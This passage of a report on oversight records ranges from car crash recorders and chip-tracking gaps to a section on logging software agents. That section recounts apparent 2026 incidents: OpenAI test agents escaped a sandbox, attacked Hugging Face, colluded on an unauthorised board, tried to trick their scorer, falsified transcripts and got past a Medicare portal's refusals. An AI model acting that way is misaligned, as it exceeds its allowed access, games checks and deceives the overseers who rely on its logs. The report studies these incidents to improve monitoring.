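A car has more room for recording equipment than a small drone, and investigators can usually recover the equipment after a crash. They first want to know whether the driver or the software was in control. UN Regulation 157 requires a recorder that shows this in cars with automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. European countries and Japan apply the regulation, but the United States does not.

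The recorder stores the date and time, to the second, of events such as the system switching on or off, asking the driver to take over, starting an emergency manoeuvre and detecting a collision. If the system switches off, it also stores the reason, such as the driver turning the wheel or pressing the brake.

Suppose the record shows that the system was on at 10:04:00, asked the driver to take over at 10:04:12 and detected a collision at 10:04:15, with no takeover in between. The software was still driving at impact, and the driver had three seconds' warning. If the record instead showed the driver taking over at 10:03:50, investigators would focus on the driver's actions. In either case, to explain why the car crashed, they would also need its speed and braking from an ordinary event data recorder, which typically covers about five seconds before impact, and ideally the camera footage.

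California requires more detail from companies testing or operating autonomous cars there. Their cars have to save sensor data for at least the 30 seconds before a collision. An investigator could use this data to check whether the car detected a pedestrian and when it began to brake.

Operators of driverless taxis also receive live telemetry, so that staff can see where each car is and help one that gets stuck. The data can cover a whole journey and survive a crash that destroys the car. But the company decides much of what the cars send and how long to keep it, and an outside investigator usually has to ask the company for it.

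| Record | What an investigator can reconstruct | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 recorder | Whether the software or the driver was in control | Speed, route and what the sensors detected |
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and force of impact | Anything before the last few seconds |
| Live fleet telemetry | The whole route, and sometimes video | Data the company did not send or keep |
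| Crash report to a regulator | When and where the crash happened, and the company's account of it | Crashes the company did not know about, and details it omitted |

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports under a Standing General Order first issued in 2021. The order covers both automated driving systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software switched itself off just before impact.

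An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days, instead of one, to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone died or went to hospital. They report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly. The order does not require them to submit raw sensor data with every report, but NHTSA can ask for more information.

The reports are poor evidence for comparing companies. A company that receives live telemetry from every car will learn of minor crashes that another company never hears about, so its better data may make it seem less safe. The reports also omit the distance each fleet has driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

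Crash reports can also be incomplete. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the car had recorded it. The company later paid penalties and admitted to submitting a false report. From the crash report alone, the regulator would have known where the car was and that it had hit someone, but not that it had then dragged her.

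### Robots indoors

Robots in warehouses and factories have no equivalent of Remote ID. Satellite signals are unreliable indoors, so a mobile robot usually works out its position by matching camera or laser scanner data to a stored map. It then sends its position to its owner's fleet management software.

VDA 5050, a German industry standard for communication between mobile robots and the software that controls them, defines a message with the robot's coordinates, heading, speed, battery level, errors and current task. The robot sends one at least every 30 seconds, and also when something important changes. The coordinates refer to the building's own map, so an inspector would need the map to use them. The messages could show that a robot entered a restricted aisle, but the inspector would have to get the messages from the owner.

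### The missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida shows how much a case can depend on a record that one side controls. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, went through a junction in Key Largo where the road ended and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the parked vehicle. The crash killed her and seriously injured him. The driver said he had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

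Both sides agreed that the driver had made mistakes. Tesla said he was entirely to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective, that Tesla had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and that the company's marketing had encouraged them to trust it too much.

To show what Autopilot had detected, the plaintiffs needed the data the car saved at the time of the crash. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent this data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. The plaintiffs then hired a specialist, known online as greentheonly, who recovered traces of it from the car's Autopilot computer. These traces showed that the car had sent the data to Tesla, which later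 found it on its servers.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence. Tesla denied this, and its lawyer told the newspaper that the company had handled the data clumsily but had not meant to conceal it. At trial, the plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the car had detected obstacles ahead and failed to warn the driver. Tesla argued that the data supported its account that the driver was pressing the accelerator.

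On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla said the verdict was wrong and that it would appeal.

The jury did not explain how much weight it gave to the recovered file, and it also heard evidence about Autopilot's design and marketing. But without the file, it would have had much less evidence of what the car had detected, and the driver's foot on the accelerator would have been among the clearest facts in the case. The plaintiffs got the file only because they still had the car's computer and could pay someone to examine it.

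## What can device records show about a software agent?

A software agent is an AI system that acts through computer tools. It might run commands, open web pages, edit files or send messages, often for hours without a person approving each step. It can act without any physical movement, so investigators cannot plot its path as they could a drone's. They have to work from computer records, and the company under investigation may hold the best ones, as in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

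### Why the host's location reveals little

Suppose the Toronto laboratory runs an agent on its rented server in Dublin. That server is the agent's host, the computer that runs its commands. The model that chooses the commands may run on GPUs in a different building, and the commands may change something on a third computer in another country. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Accurate locations for all of OpenAI's servers would not have revealed this. Attestation would not have helped either, since a server with approved firmware can still run an agent that does something its operator did not intend.

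A large operator may also run thousands of agents at once, many of them on the same host. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a set of cybersecurity tests, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Power readings could not have identified which agents did this.

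An agent can also send requests through other people's computers. The target of an attack may trace a request to an internet address and find only an innocent company whose server relayed it.

### Records in the agent's program, on the host and outside it

An overseer can look for evidence of an agent's actions in the agent's own program, in the records of the computer it runs on, or in records that other computers keep.

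| Place | What it captures | Who can alter it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | Instructions, the model's written reasoning, tool use and results | The operator, the developer, or an agent that gains access to the log | Effects that the tools did not report back |
| The host | Programs started, files changed, logins and network connections | Anyone with administrator rights on the host | Reasons for an action, and which agent acted if several share an account |
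| Outside the host | Network traffic, cloud-account activity and requests received by websites | Whoever runs the network, cloud account or website | Work that stays on the host, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |

The program's record, usually called a transcript, is the only one of these that normally includes the agent's task. It may also contain the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. This text is useful evidence of why an agent acted, though it may be incomplete.

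A computer's operating system logs events such as logins, and security sensors can also record details of each program that starts and each file it opens. Many companies also use device management software, which reports a computer's settings and installed programs. From these reports, an employer could learn that someone had installed an agent on a laptop, but usually not what the agent had done.

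An agent that gains administrator rights can usually tamper with these logs and sensors, just as a dishonest operator could. In July, some of OpenAI's agents gained full control of a machine in the company's research systems. An operator can reduce the risk by copying each record to a separate computer as soon as the host produces it. Someone who later takes over the host cannot change those copies.

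Outside records are harder for an agent to reach, but the operator may still control some of them. The Toronto laboratory could delete the logs of its own cloud account if its settings allowed this, but not the logs of a website that its agent visited.

### Following one download

Suppose the laboratory asks its agent to compare hospital spending in different regions. At 14:03, the agent downloads a 40-megabyte spreadsheet from a government statistics site.

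The transcript contains the laboratory's question, the model's reasoning about which figures it needs, the web address it requested, and a message confirming that the download succeeded. An investigator can read on to see whether the agent used the figures or sent them somewhere else.

A security sensor on the Dublin server records that the agent's program started a download tool, which connected to the site and created a 40-megabyte file. The sensor can also store the file's hash, so that an investigator can check whether another file is an exact copy. But if ten agents share one account, the sensor may not show which of them made the request. The operator could solve this by giving each agent its own account.

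The laboratory's network equipment records a connection from Dublin to the statistics site and about 40 megabytes of data sent back. Because the connection is encrypted, this record probably won't include the file's name. The site's log lists the file's name, the time of the request, and the address of the computer that made it.

Comparing the records can expose an error or a false entry in one of them. If the transcript shows one 40-megabyte file but the network record shows 4 gigabytes, either the transcript is incomplete or another program was using the connection. The host's sensor could show which program received the data.

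The comparison works only if the records have reliable times. The OpenAI transcripts that METR studied included approximate start and end times for each agent, but no times for individual actions. METR estimated those and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

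Hugging Face was the first to find the intrusion, using security software in which an AI model searched telemetry for suspicious patterns. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. These records showed that an automated system had carried out the attack, but Hugging Face still did not know which model the system used.

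OpenAI did not know either. In its *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity on its own research systems that had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating that alert the next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

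The two companies therefore identified the attacker by comparing records, nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI announced this publicly the next day, 21 July, and later updated the announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and gaining internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same type of cybersecurity test but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff investigating an outage found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The monitoring tool worked on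 27 June but staff misjudged its alert, so more sensors would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

Investigators used the records to reconstruct the attack in great detail. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, mostly from logs the agents had left on an outside computing service (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). METR estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack, based on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the models' reasoning.

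The transcripts also changed the explanation for the attack. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test, a reasonable guess given the systems and files they targeted. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. METR's account has more direct evidence, because many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible.

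METR estimates that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. It found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts in small-scale tests. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Investigators should therefore check important steps in a transcript against records outside the agent's reach, such as those Hugging Face kept.

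The investigation was less independent than a regulator's inspection would be. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. METR says it took no payment and that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. Fortune (2026) points out that the review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

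Fortune also reports that outside researchers, without any help from OpenAI, discovered that agents had been leaving messages on a public German wiki, where moderators began deleting the pages in June. The activity stopped soon after visits to the wiki from sources linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. That is plausible, but the visits alone cannot show what the employees knew or did.

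### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took much longer to discover the Medicare intrusion. In an internal test, the company had asked an agent to research public medical spending. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent gained unauthorised access to the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It was reviewing old records from "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", in the company's words, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It notified the government on 10 September.

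| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | 20 July, 9 days later | 11 August, 54 days later |
| OpenAI notifies the victim | 20 July | 10 September, 30 days after discovery |
| Public announcement | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 23 September by Australia's prime minister |

OpenAI said it spent the month between discovering the intrusion and giving notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was necessary, but the company could have sent a preliminary warning. Mynavi News reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not mention the intrusion.

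The notice then went to an email address for security tips from the public. Information Age reports that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the security flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email.

Australian systems did not detect the intrusion themselves. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the blocks. If the portal logged those refusals, the log may have contained signs of the problem in June. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why its systems missed the access.

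### Reading the records in time

OpenAI had records of its agents' activity in both cases, but did not recognise what they showed until later. It had been using AI models to monitor the reasoning of some agents, mostly those employees used for coding rather than those in research tests. OpenAI is now extending this monitoring to training and testing, and adding sensors on hosts and networks. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

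OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company made the claim after studying that attack, and METR's investigation did not cover the planned fixes. A better test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not seen. The rule about pausing may matter as much as the faster alerts, since it changes what staff should do when they are unsure, as they might have been on 27 June.

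Reading this many records would be expensive for outside overseers. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so METR's researchers relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

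### Agent identifiers

Even a complete log may not show who is responsible for an agent. Many of OpenAI's test agents used the same credential for an internal server, so the credential alone could not identify the agent behind a request. Agents on the message board used names they had made up. METR traced messages to particular agents by searching the transcripts, which Hugging Face could not have done during the attack.

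*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which would tell others that they are dealing with an AI agent and which one, alongside real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. A model's name would not be specific enough, since thousands of customers may be using the same model.

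*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds the idea of identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company with legal responsibility for it. The process could work as follows:

1. The company that provides the agent checks who the operator is and issues an identifier for that run.
2. The provider's software attaches the identifier to each request and signs it with a key that the agent cannot read.
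3. The website checks the signature and stores the identifier in its log.
4. If the agent causes harm, the website sends the identifier and the time to the provider, which looks up the operator and the transcript.

If the Dublin agent's download had carried such an identifier, the statistics site's operators could have traced the download to the Toronto laboratory, even though the request came from a server in Ireland. They would need the laboratory's name only if something went wrong.

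Companies have since introduced parts of this system. In 2025, OpenAI began signing the web requests of its ChatGPT agent, a product that browses websites for users. A site can check the signature against OpenAI's published key, a protection that drones' Remote ID messages lack. A valid signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's product, but the site still has to ask OpenAI which customer was responsible. In the same year, Microsoft introduced Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own accounts in a company's directory so that the company can tell an agent's actions from those of the employee who uses it.

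Signed identifiers would probably not have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents used other people's credentials and relayed requests through outside services, so a signature that OpenAI's software attached to normal traffic might never have reached Hugging Face. An identifier could have helped more in the Medicare case. If the agent's requests had carried one, Services Australia could have traced them to OpenAI in June, but only if its staff had noticed them.

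A dishonest operator can also leave the identifier off. Websites could refuse sensitive requests from automated visitors without one, which would give honest operators a reason to adopt identifiers. Websites would still have to recognise agents that pose as people using ordinary web browsers.

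## What happens to oversight when tracking is switched off?

An operator can leave the identifier off an agent or stop a server from reporting. Suppose the cloud company's server in Dublin normally sends a report every two minutes, and then the reports stop. This is a tracking gap, a period in which a device that should report does not. The server may be on its way to another country, or someone may have accidentally unplugged its network cable.

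### Why reports stop

| Cause | What might have happened in Dublin | What the overseer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A network switch failed | Nothing until someone repairs it |
| Lawful switch-off | The company shut the server down for maintenance | Nothing, ideally after a warning |
| Refusal to enrol | The company never installed the reporting software | Nothing at any time |
| Removal | Someone uninstalled the software or took away a sensor | Nothing from then on |
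| Falsified reports | Someone replaced the true readings with invented ones | Reports that look normal |

When reports stop, the overseer cannot tell from that alone which of the first four causes is responsible. Falsified reports are harder to deal with because the overseer does not know there is a gap to investigate. An AI system could also falsify the reports itself, as OpenAI's test agents did with parts of their transcripts.

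While tracking is off, the overseer cannot tell where the server is. It may also lose continuity of knowledge, the term nuclear inspectors use for an unbroken record of an item. If the operator faces no consequences, tracking deters others less. And if the operators who stop reporting differ from those who continue, the remaining data no longer represents the whole fleet.

Overseers lose little more than ten minutes of coverage in a ten-minute outage. If a company never enrols its 5,000 chips, there is no gap in the records, but overseers can have an inaccurate view of the fleet for years.

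### How much silence reveals

Suppose there are 100,000 chips abroad that ought to report, and smugglers have diverted 500 of them. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Smugglers have a reason to stop the reports, so 95% of the diverted chips, or 475, are silent. Some of the 99,500 honest chips will be silent too. If 2% of them are offline, that makes 1,990, and the share of silent chips that are diverted is:

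475 / (475 + 1,990) ≈ 19%

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of honest silence.

| Honest chips | Silent and honest | Silent and diverted | Share of silent chips that are diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% are offline | About 100 | 475 | 83% |
| 2% are offline | 1,990 | 475 | 19% |
| 60% never enrolled, and 2% of the rest are offline | 60,496 | 475 | 0.8% |

The smugglers behave the same way in every row. Silence is strong evidence of diversion only when nearly all honest chips report nearly all the time. When 60% of honest chips never enrolled, silence is very weak evidence, because 0.8% of silent chips are diverted, barely more than the 0.5% of all chips. An inspector who looked for ten randomly chosen silent chips would have about an 8% chance of finding that at least one had been diverted. With compulsory enrolment and 2% of honest chips offline, the chance would be 88%.

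The main weakness of opt-in tracking is that an honest company that sees no point in enrolling looks the same as a smuggler. Reports from the enrolled chips are still reassuring if they are true, since only 25 of the roughly 39,000 chips that report are diverted. But those reports mostly cover companies that were probably honest anyway.

The overseer could concentrate on chips that enrolled and later stopped reporting. Suppose 100 of the 475 diverted chips that are not reporting had once been enrolled. They would make up about 11% of the 896 chips that stopped reporting, a share high enough to make inspections well worthwhile. The other 375 would still be hard to find among some 60,000 chips that never enrolled.

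NVIDIA's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for foreign neoclouds should therefore make missing tracking data from those companies more informative, even if the software does not improve. Missing data from buyers not covered by the requirement should be no more informative than before.

Waiting also helps, because operators repair genuine faults. If they fix half of them each week, the number of chips silent because of genuine faults falls from 1,990 to about 250 after three weeks, and roughly two-thirds of the chips still silent are diverted. However, diverted chips can be used during the delay. In three weeks, 1,000 chips as fast as the H100 could perform about 7 × 10²³ operations at 40% utilisation.

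The calculation also depends on how common diversion is. In a region where smugglers have diverted 5% of the chips and another 2% are silent for honest reasons, 71% of silent chips would be diverted. An overseer would have good reason to look there first, although honest companies in that region would face more suspicion when a broken cable silenced their chips.

Real faults also come in clusters. One failed switch could silence 1,500 chips in a single hall, and the overseer might need only one phone call to learn why. Overseers should therefore count silent sites as well as silent chips.

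### Telling a switch-off from a fault

Researchers have measured deliberate gaps in the tracking of fishing ships. Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts their position so that other ships can avoid them. Satellites also pick up these signals, which researchers use to follow fishing fleets.

Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, searched 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019 for gaps that crews had probably caused on purpose. They first set aside gaps that had likely innocent causes:

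- gaps within 50 nautical miles of the shore, where signals from many ships interfere with one another;
- gaps in areas where satellites usually receive ten or fewer positions per vessel per day;
- gaps shorter than 12 hours, because too few satellites may have been overhead.

They then kept only gaps that began after good reception, which they defined as at least 14 positions in the previous 12 hours. A vessel that disappears for half a day after sending a clear signal is more likely to have switched off its tracking than one whose signal was already patchy.

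When tested on gaps with known causes, this rule wrongly flagged 3.72% of the unintentional gaps, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were intentional. The 86% figure would be lower where intentional gaps were rarer, for the same reason as in the chip example.

The rule identified 55,368 suspected switch-offs. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the study area had at least one, and together the gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the fleet's time at sea. The lower figure counts at most two weeks of each gap, because it is hard to estimate where a vessel went during a longer one.

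Some of these crews were probably hiding illegal fishing. The waters next to Argentina's fishing zone accounted for 16% of the hidden hours. One vessel, the Oyang 77, switched off its tracking nine times there before the coast guard caught it and authorities charged it with illegal fishing. Switch-offs were also common near loitering refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on a catch at sea before anyone in port sees it.

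Other crews had lawful reasons. Tuna boats went silent in waters with many pirate attacks. American trawlers off Alaska probably wanted to hide good fishing grounds from competitors, and US authorities could still follow them through a separate, confidential system. In one case, a crew switched off the ship's transponder, but another on the fishing gear kept broadcasting and revealed a transfer of fish to a cargo vessel. Both vessels had permission. Welch and colleagues therefore suggest using gaps in tracking to decide where to send patrols and which ships to inspect in port, rather than treating them as proof of an offence.

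An overseer of chips could use a similar filter. A server that reported every two minutes for a year and then stopped, while its neighbours in the same hall kept reporting, deserves more attention than one that stopped along with its whole building during a storm. Gaps with innocent causes should also be rarer and easier to explain in a data centre than on the open ocean, because servers have fixed connections and staff nearby.

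The comparison is weaker when it comes to catching the offender. A fishing crew has to land its catch, so inspectors can wait in port. But a smuggled chip can stay in one building for years while its owner sends its output over the internet.

### Devices that never report

Searching for interrupted signals misses ships that never broadcast at all. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo and colleagues (2024) used deep-learning models to find vessels in satellite images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021, and combined the results with the positions that ships had broadcast. They found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, and that 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity was missing from public tracking systems.

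These percentages should not be added to the 3.2–6.0% that Welch and colleagues found, because that figure measures time lost to gaps in the signals of vessels that do broadcast, far from shore. Together, though, the two studies suggest that anyone who examined only the interrupted signals would badly underestimate how much fishing goes unseen. Much of that fishing may be legal. Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels are hidden* notes that the law does not require every boat to broadcast.

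The missing ships also distorted estimates of where fishing took place. Public tracking data had suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing within their borders, but in the satellite images, seven of every ten fishing vessels were in Asia.

The same thing could happen with chips. Suppose one country has 10,000 chips and 90% of them are enrolled, while another has 30,000 and 20% are enrolled. The overseer would see 9,000 chips in the first country and 6,000 in the second, and might send most of its inspectors to the wrong one.

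Satellites would not correct this mistake, because they can photograph a data centre's roof but not the chips under it. An overseer of chips does have a manufacturer's count, which the researchers at sea lacked. If NVIDIA's records show that it supplied 40,000 chips for the two countries and 15,000 report, then 25,000 are unaccounted for. The subtraction doesn't show where those chips are, and some may simply be in boxes or scrapped.

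### What inspectors could not recover in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has the longest public record of how a gap in monitoring affects later inspections. Under a 2015 agreement that limited its nuclear programme, Iran accepted more monitoring than its ordinary obligations required. This included extra cameras to watch activities such as the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

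Iran stopped carrying out the agreement in February 2021 but let the equipment keep running. Under the arrangement described in IAEA (2022), the recordings were to stay under seal in Iran until it returned to the agreement. The inspectors could not watch the recordings, so they lost current coverage, but they still hoped to preserve continuity of knowledge. However, according to the IAEA, an earlier loss of data had already made it impossible to recover the full history of two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows.

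On 8 June 2022, Iran asked the IAEA to remove monitoring equipment. Over the next three days, inspectors removed 27 cameras, a device that measured enrichment at the Natanz plant and another that measured flow at a heavy-water plant. About 40 other cameras stayed because a separate safeguards agreement covered them, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said his inspectors would lose continuity of knowledge in three or four weeks. After that, he said, the state of the programme would be "anybody's guess", as The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"* reports.

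Three months later, the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) set out the steps needed to repair the gap in monitoring. Iran would have to hand over all its records for the period without cameras. The inspectors would have to check those records, apply extra measures and establish that the sealed recordings were complete and accurate. Even if all this went well, they expected "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had.

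By September 2025, the IAEA had concluded that it would not be able to restore continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and current stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, according to its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

New cameras record only what happens after someone installs them. An inspector who returned today could count the centrifuges Iran showed her, but she could not tell whether Iran had made others in the meantime and stored them elsewhere. According to Crisis Group, Grossi told reporters in 2022 that a lapse would also make a new agreement harder, because nobody could sign one "without knowing what your baseline is".

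A separate gap opened in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then suspended cooperation. This time the agency lost track of the uranium itself. It estimated that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA described this loss as urgent but did not call it permanent, presumably because inspectors could still weigh the uranium if they regained access. However, IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify the stock, the greater the risk that it would be unable to give any assurance about it.

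Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by 13 November 2026. They had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. They did not know exactly where one enrichment plant was. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran told them about the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025 and they planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began.

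The IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material in Iran. The inspectors could not rule out diversion, but this does not mean that Iran has diverted anything.

The reasons for the gap are also disputed, and it may be continuing for a different reason than the one that started it. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and a new war that began in February 2026 hit nuclear facilities again. The European Union, through its diplomatic service (EEAS), maintains that no technical reason prevents the inspectors from returning and that Iran has not let them in.

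AI chips are in one respect easier to account for after a gap in tracking than centrifuges are, because the maker knows how many it produced and each one has a serial number and a secret key. If the eight chips in Dublin stop responding in May and all eight respond quickly to a landmark server in July, the overseer can again be fairly confident of where they are.

When tracking resumes, it cannot recover what the chips did during the gap. By the ceiling given in the earlier section, eight chips running at full speed for 60 days could perform about 4 × 10²² operations, far too few for a training run that needs 10²⁵. Over the same period, a site with 10,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for several such runs, and the operator could copy the finished models elsewhere before tracking resumed. Servers could store signed readings during an outage and send them later, much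 as the cameras in Iran did until June 2022. This would fill the gap left by a network failure, but not one in which the chip's owner had deliberately stopped the recording.

Iran is also an extreme case because it is a state under military attack. Most chip owners are companies that want to keep buying chips, so a supplier can put pressure on them that the IAEA could not put on Iran.

### The helicopter over Washington

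A crash in January 2025 shows that overseers can sometimes still see what is happening after a signal is lost. A US Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board.

Most aircraft in busy US airspace must broadcast their satellite position through equipment called ADS-B Out, but the helicopter was not doing so. The House Oversight Committee (2025) criticised the Army for having the equipment off during a training flight. McKenny (2026) reports in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that US rules exempt sensitive missions and that the brigade's own procedures barred crews from broadcasting on missions.

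The equipment also seems to have been broken. Thurber (2025) reports in *ADS-B Issues Didn't Hamper ATC in DCA Midair Collision* that it had not worked for 730 days, and that the Army did not test such installations until after the accident. The transmitter could therefore have been lawfully switched off and faulty at the same time. People don't notice that a transmitter has failed if they aren't expecting a signal from it. An operator allowed to keep some chips offline should therefore have to switch reporting on periodically to show that it still works.

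Controllers in the tower could still see the helicopter on radar, and its older transponder kept sending its identity and altitude until the collision. "There was no question where that aircraft was," an Army general said, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Testimony by the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, supports him on this point. Homendy (2026) says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before the collision. The controller, who had up to 12 aircraft on his frequency, asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet, and they said they could. He also told them to pass behind it, but they did not hear that instruction because one of them had pressed a microphone key at the same moment.

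The pilots lacked position data more than anyone else. The jet had no ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts. Its crew saw the helicopter about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew never realised that they were about to collide. A columnist in FLYING argues that working ADS-B In and Out on both aircraft would "almost certainly" have prevented the accident. Better cockpit warnings could plausibly have given the crews time to turn, but the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) emphasises failures at the Federal Aviation Administration and the Army in designing airspace, overseeing safety and managing risk. The board also recommended requiring ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is already compulsory, according to AVBrief's *NTSB Final Report on DCA Collision Drops*.

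The case supports having a second source of data that does not fail along with the first. This is harder to arrange for AI chips, because unplugging one cable stops both Fleet Intelligence and a landmark server's timing checks. A meter on the building's power supply would keep working, but it could not identify the chips.

A quick response matters much less for chips. The controller had seconds to resolve a conflict between two aircraft, while an overseer who notices that a server has stopped reporting can usually wait a day to ask about it. The helicopter's crew were also not trying to hide from the tower, so the crash is weak evidence of how well a second source works against an operator who is.

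### How an overseer can respond

The easiest response is to ask the operator what happened. More forceful responses can achieve more, but they do more damage when the operator is honest and the cause is a broken switch.

| Response | What it can achieve | Harm to an honest operator |
|---|---|---|
| Query | An explanation, which later evidence may contradict | A little staff time |
| Inspection | A count of the chips that are there now | Disruption and the cost of the visit |
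| Halt to sales | Pressure to cooperate, and no further chips to divert | Delayed expansion, and perhaps lost customers |
| Loss of licence | An end to the operator's legal supply or service | Possible closure of the business |
| Automatic shutdown | An end to the chip's work, if the mechanism functions | An immediate outage for everyone using it |

The invented figures from earlier can show how sure an overseer should be before choosing each one. Let B be the benefit of applying a response to one diverted chip, and C the harm of applying it to one honest chip. If the overseer treats every silent chip alike, the response is worthwhile when:

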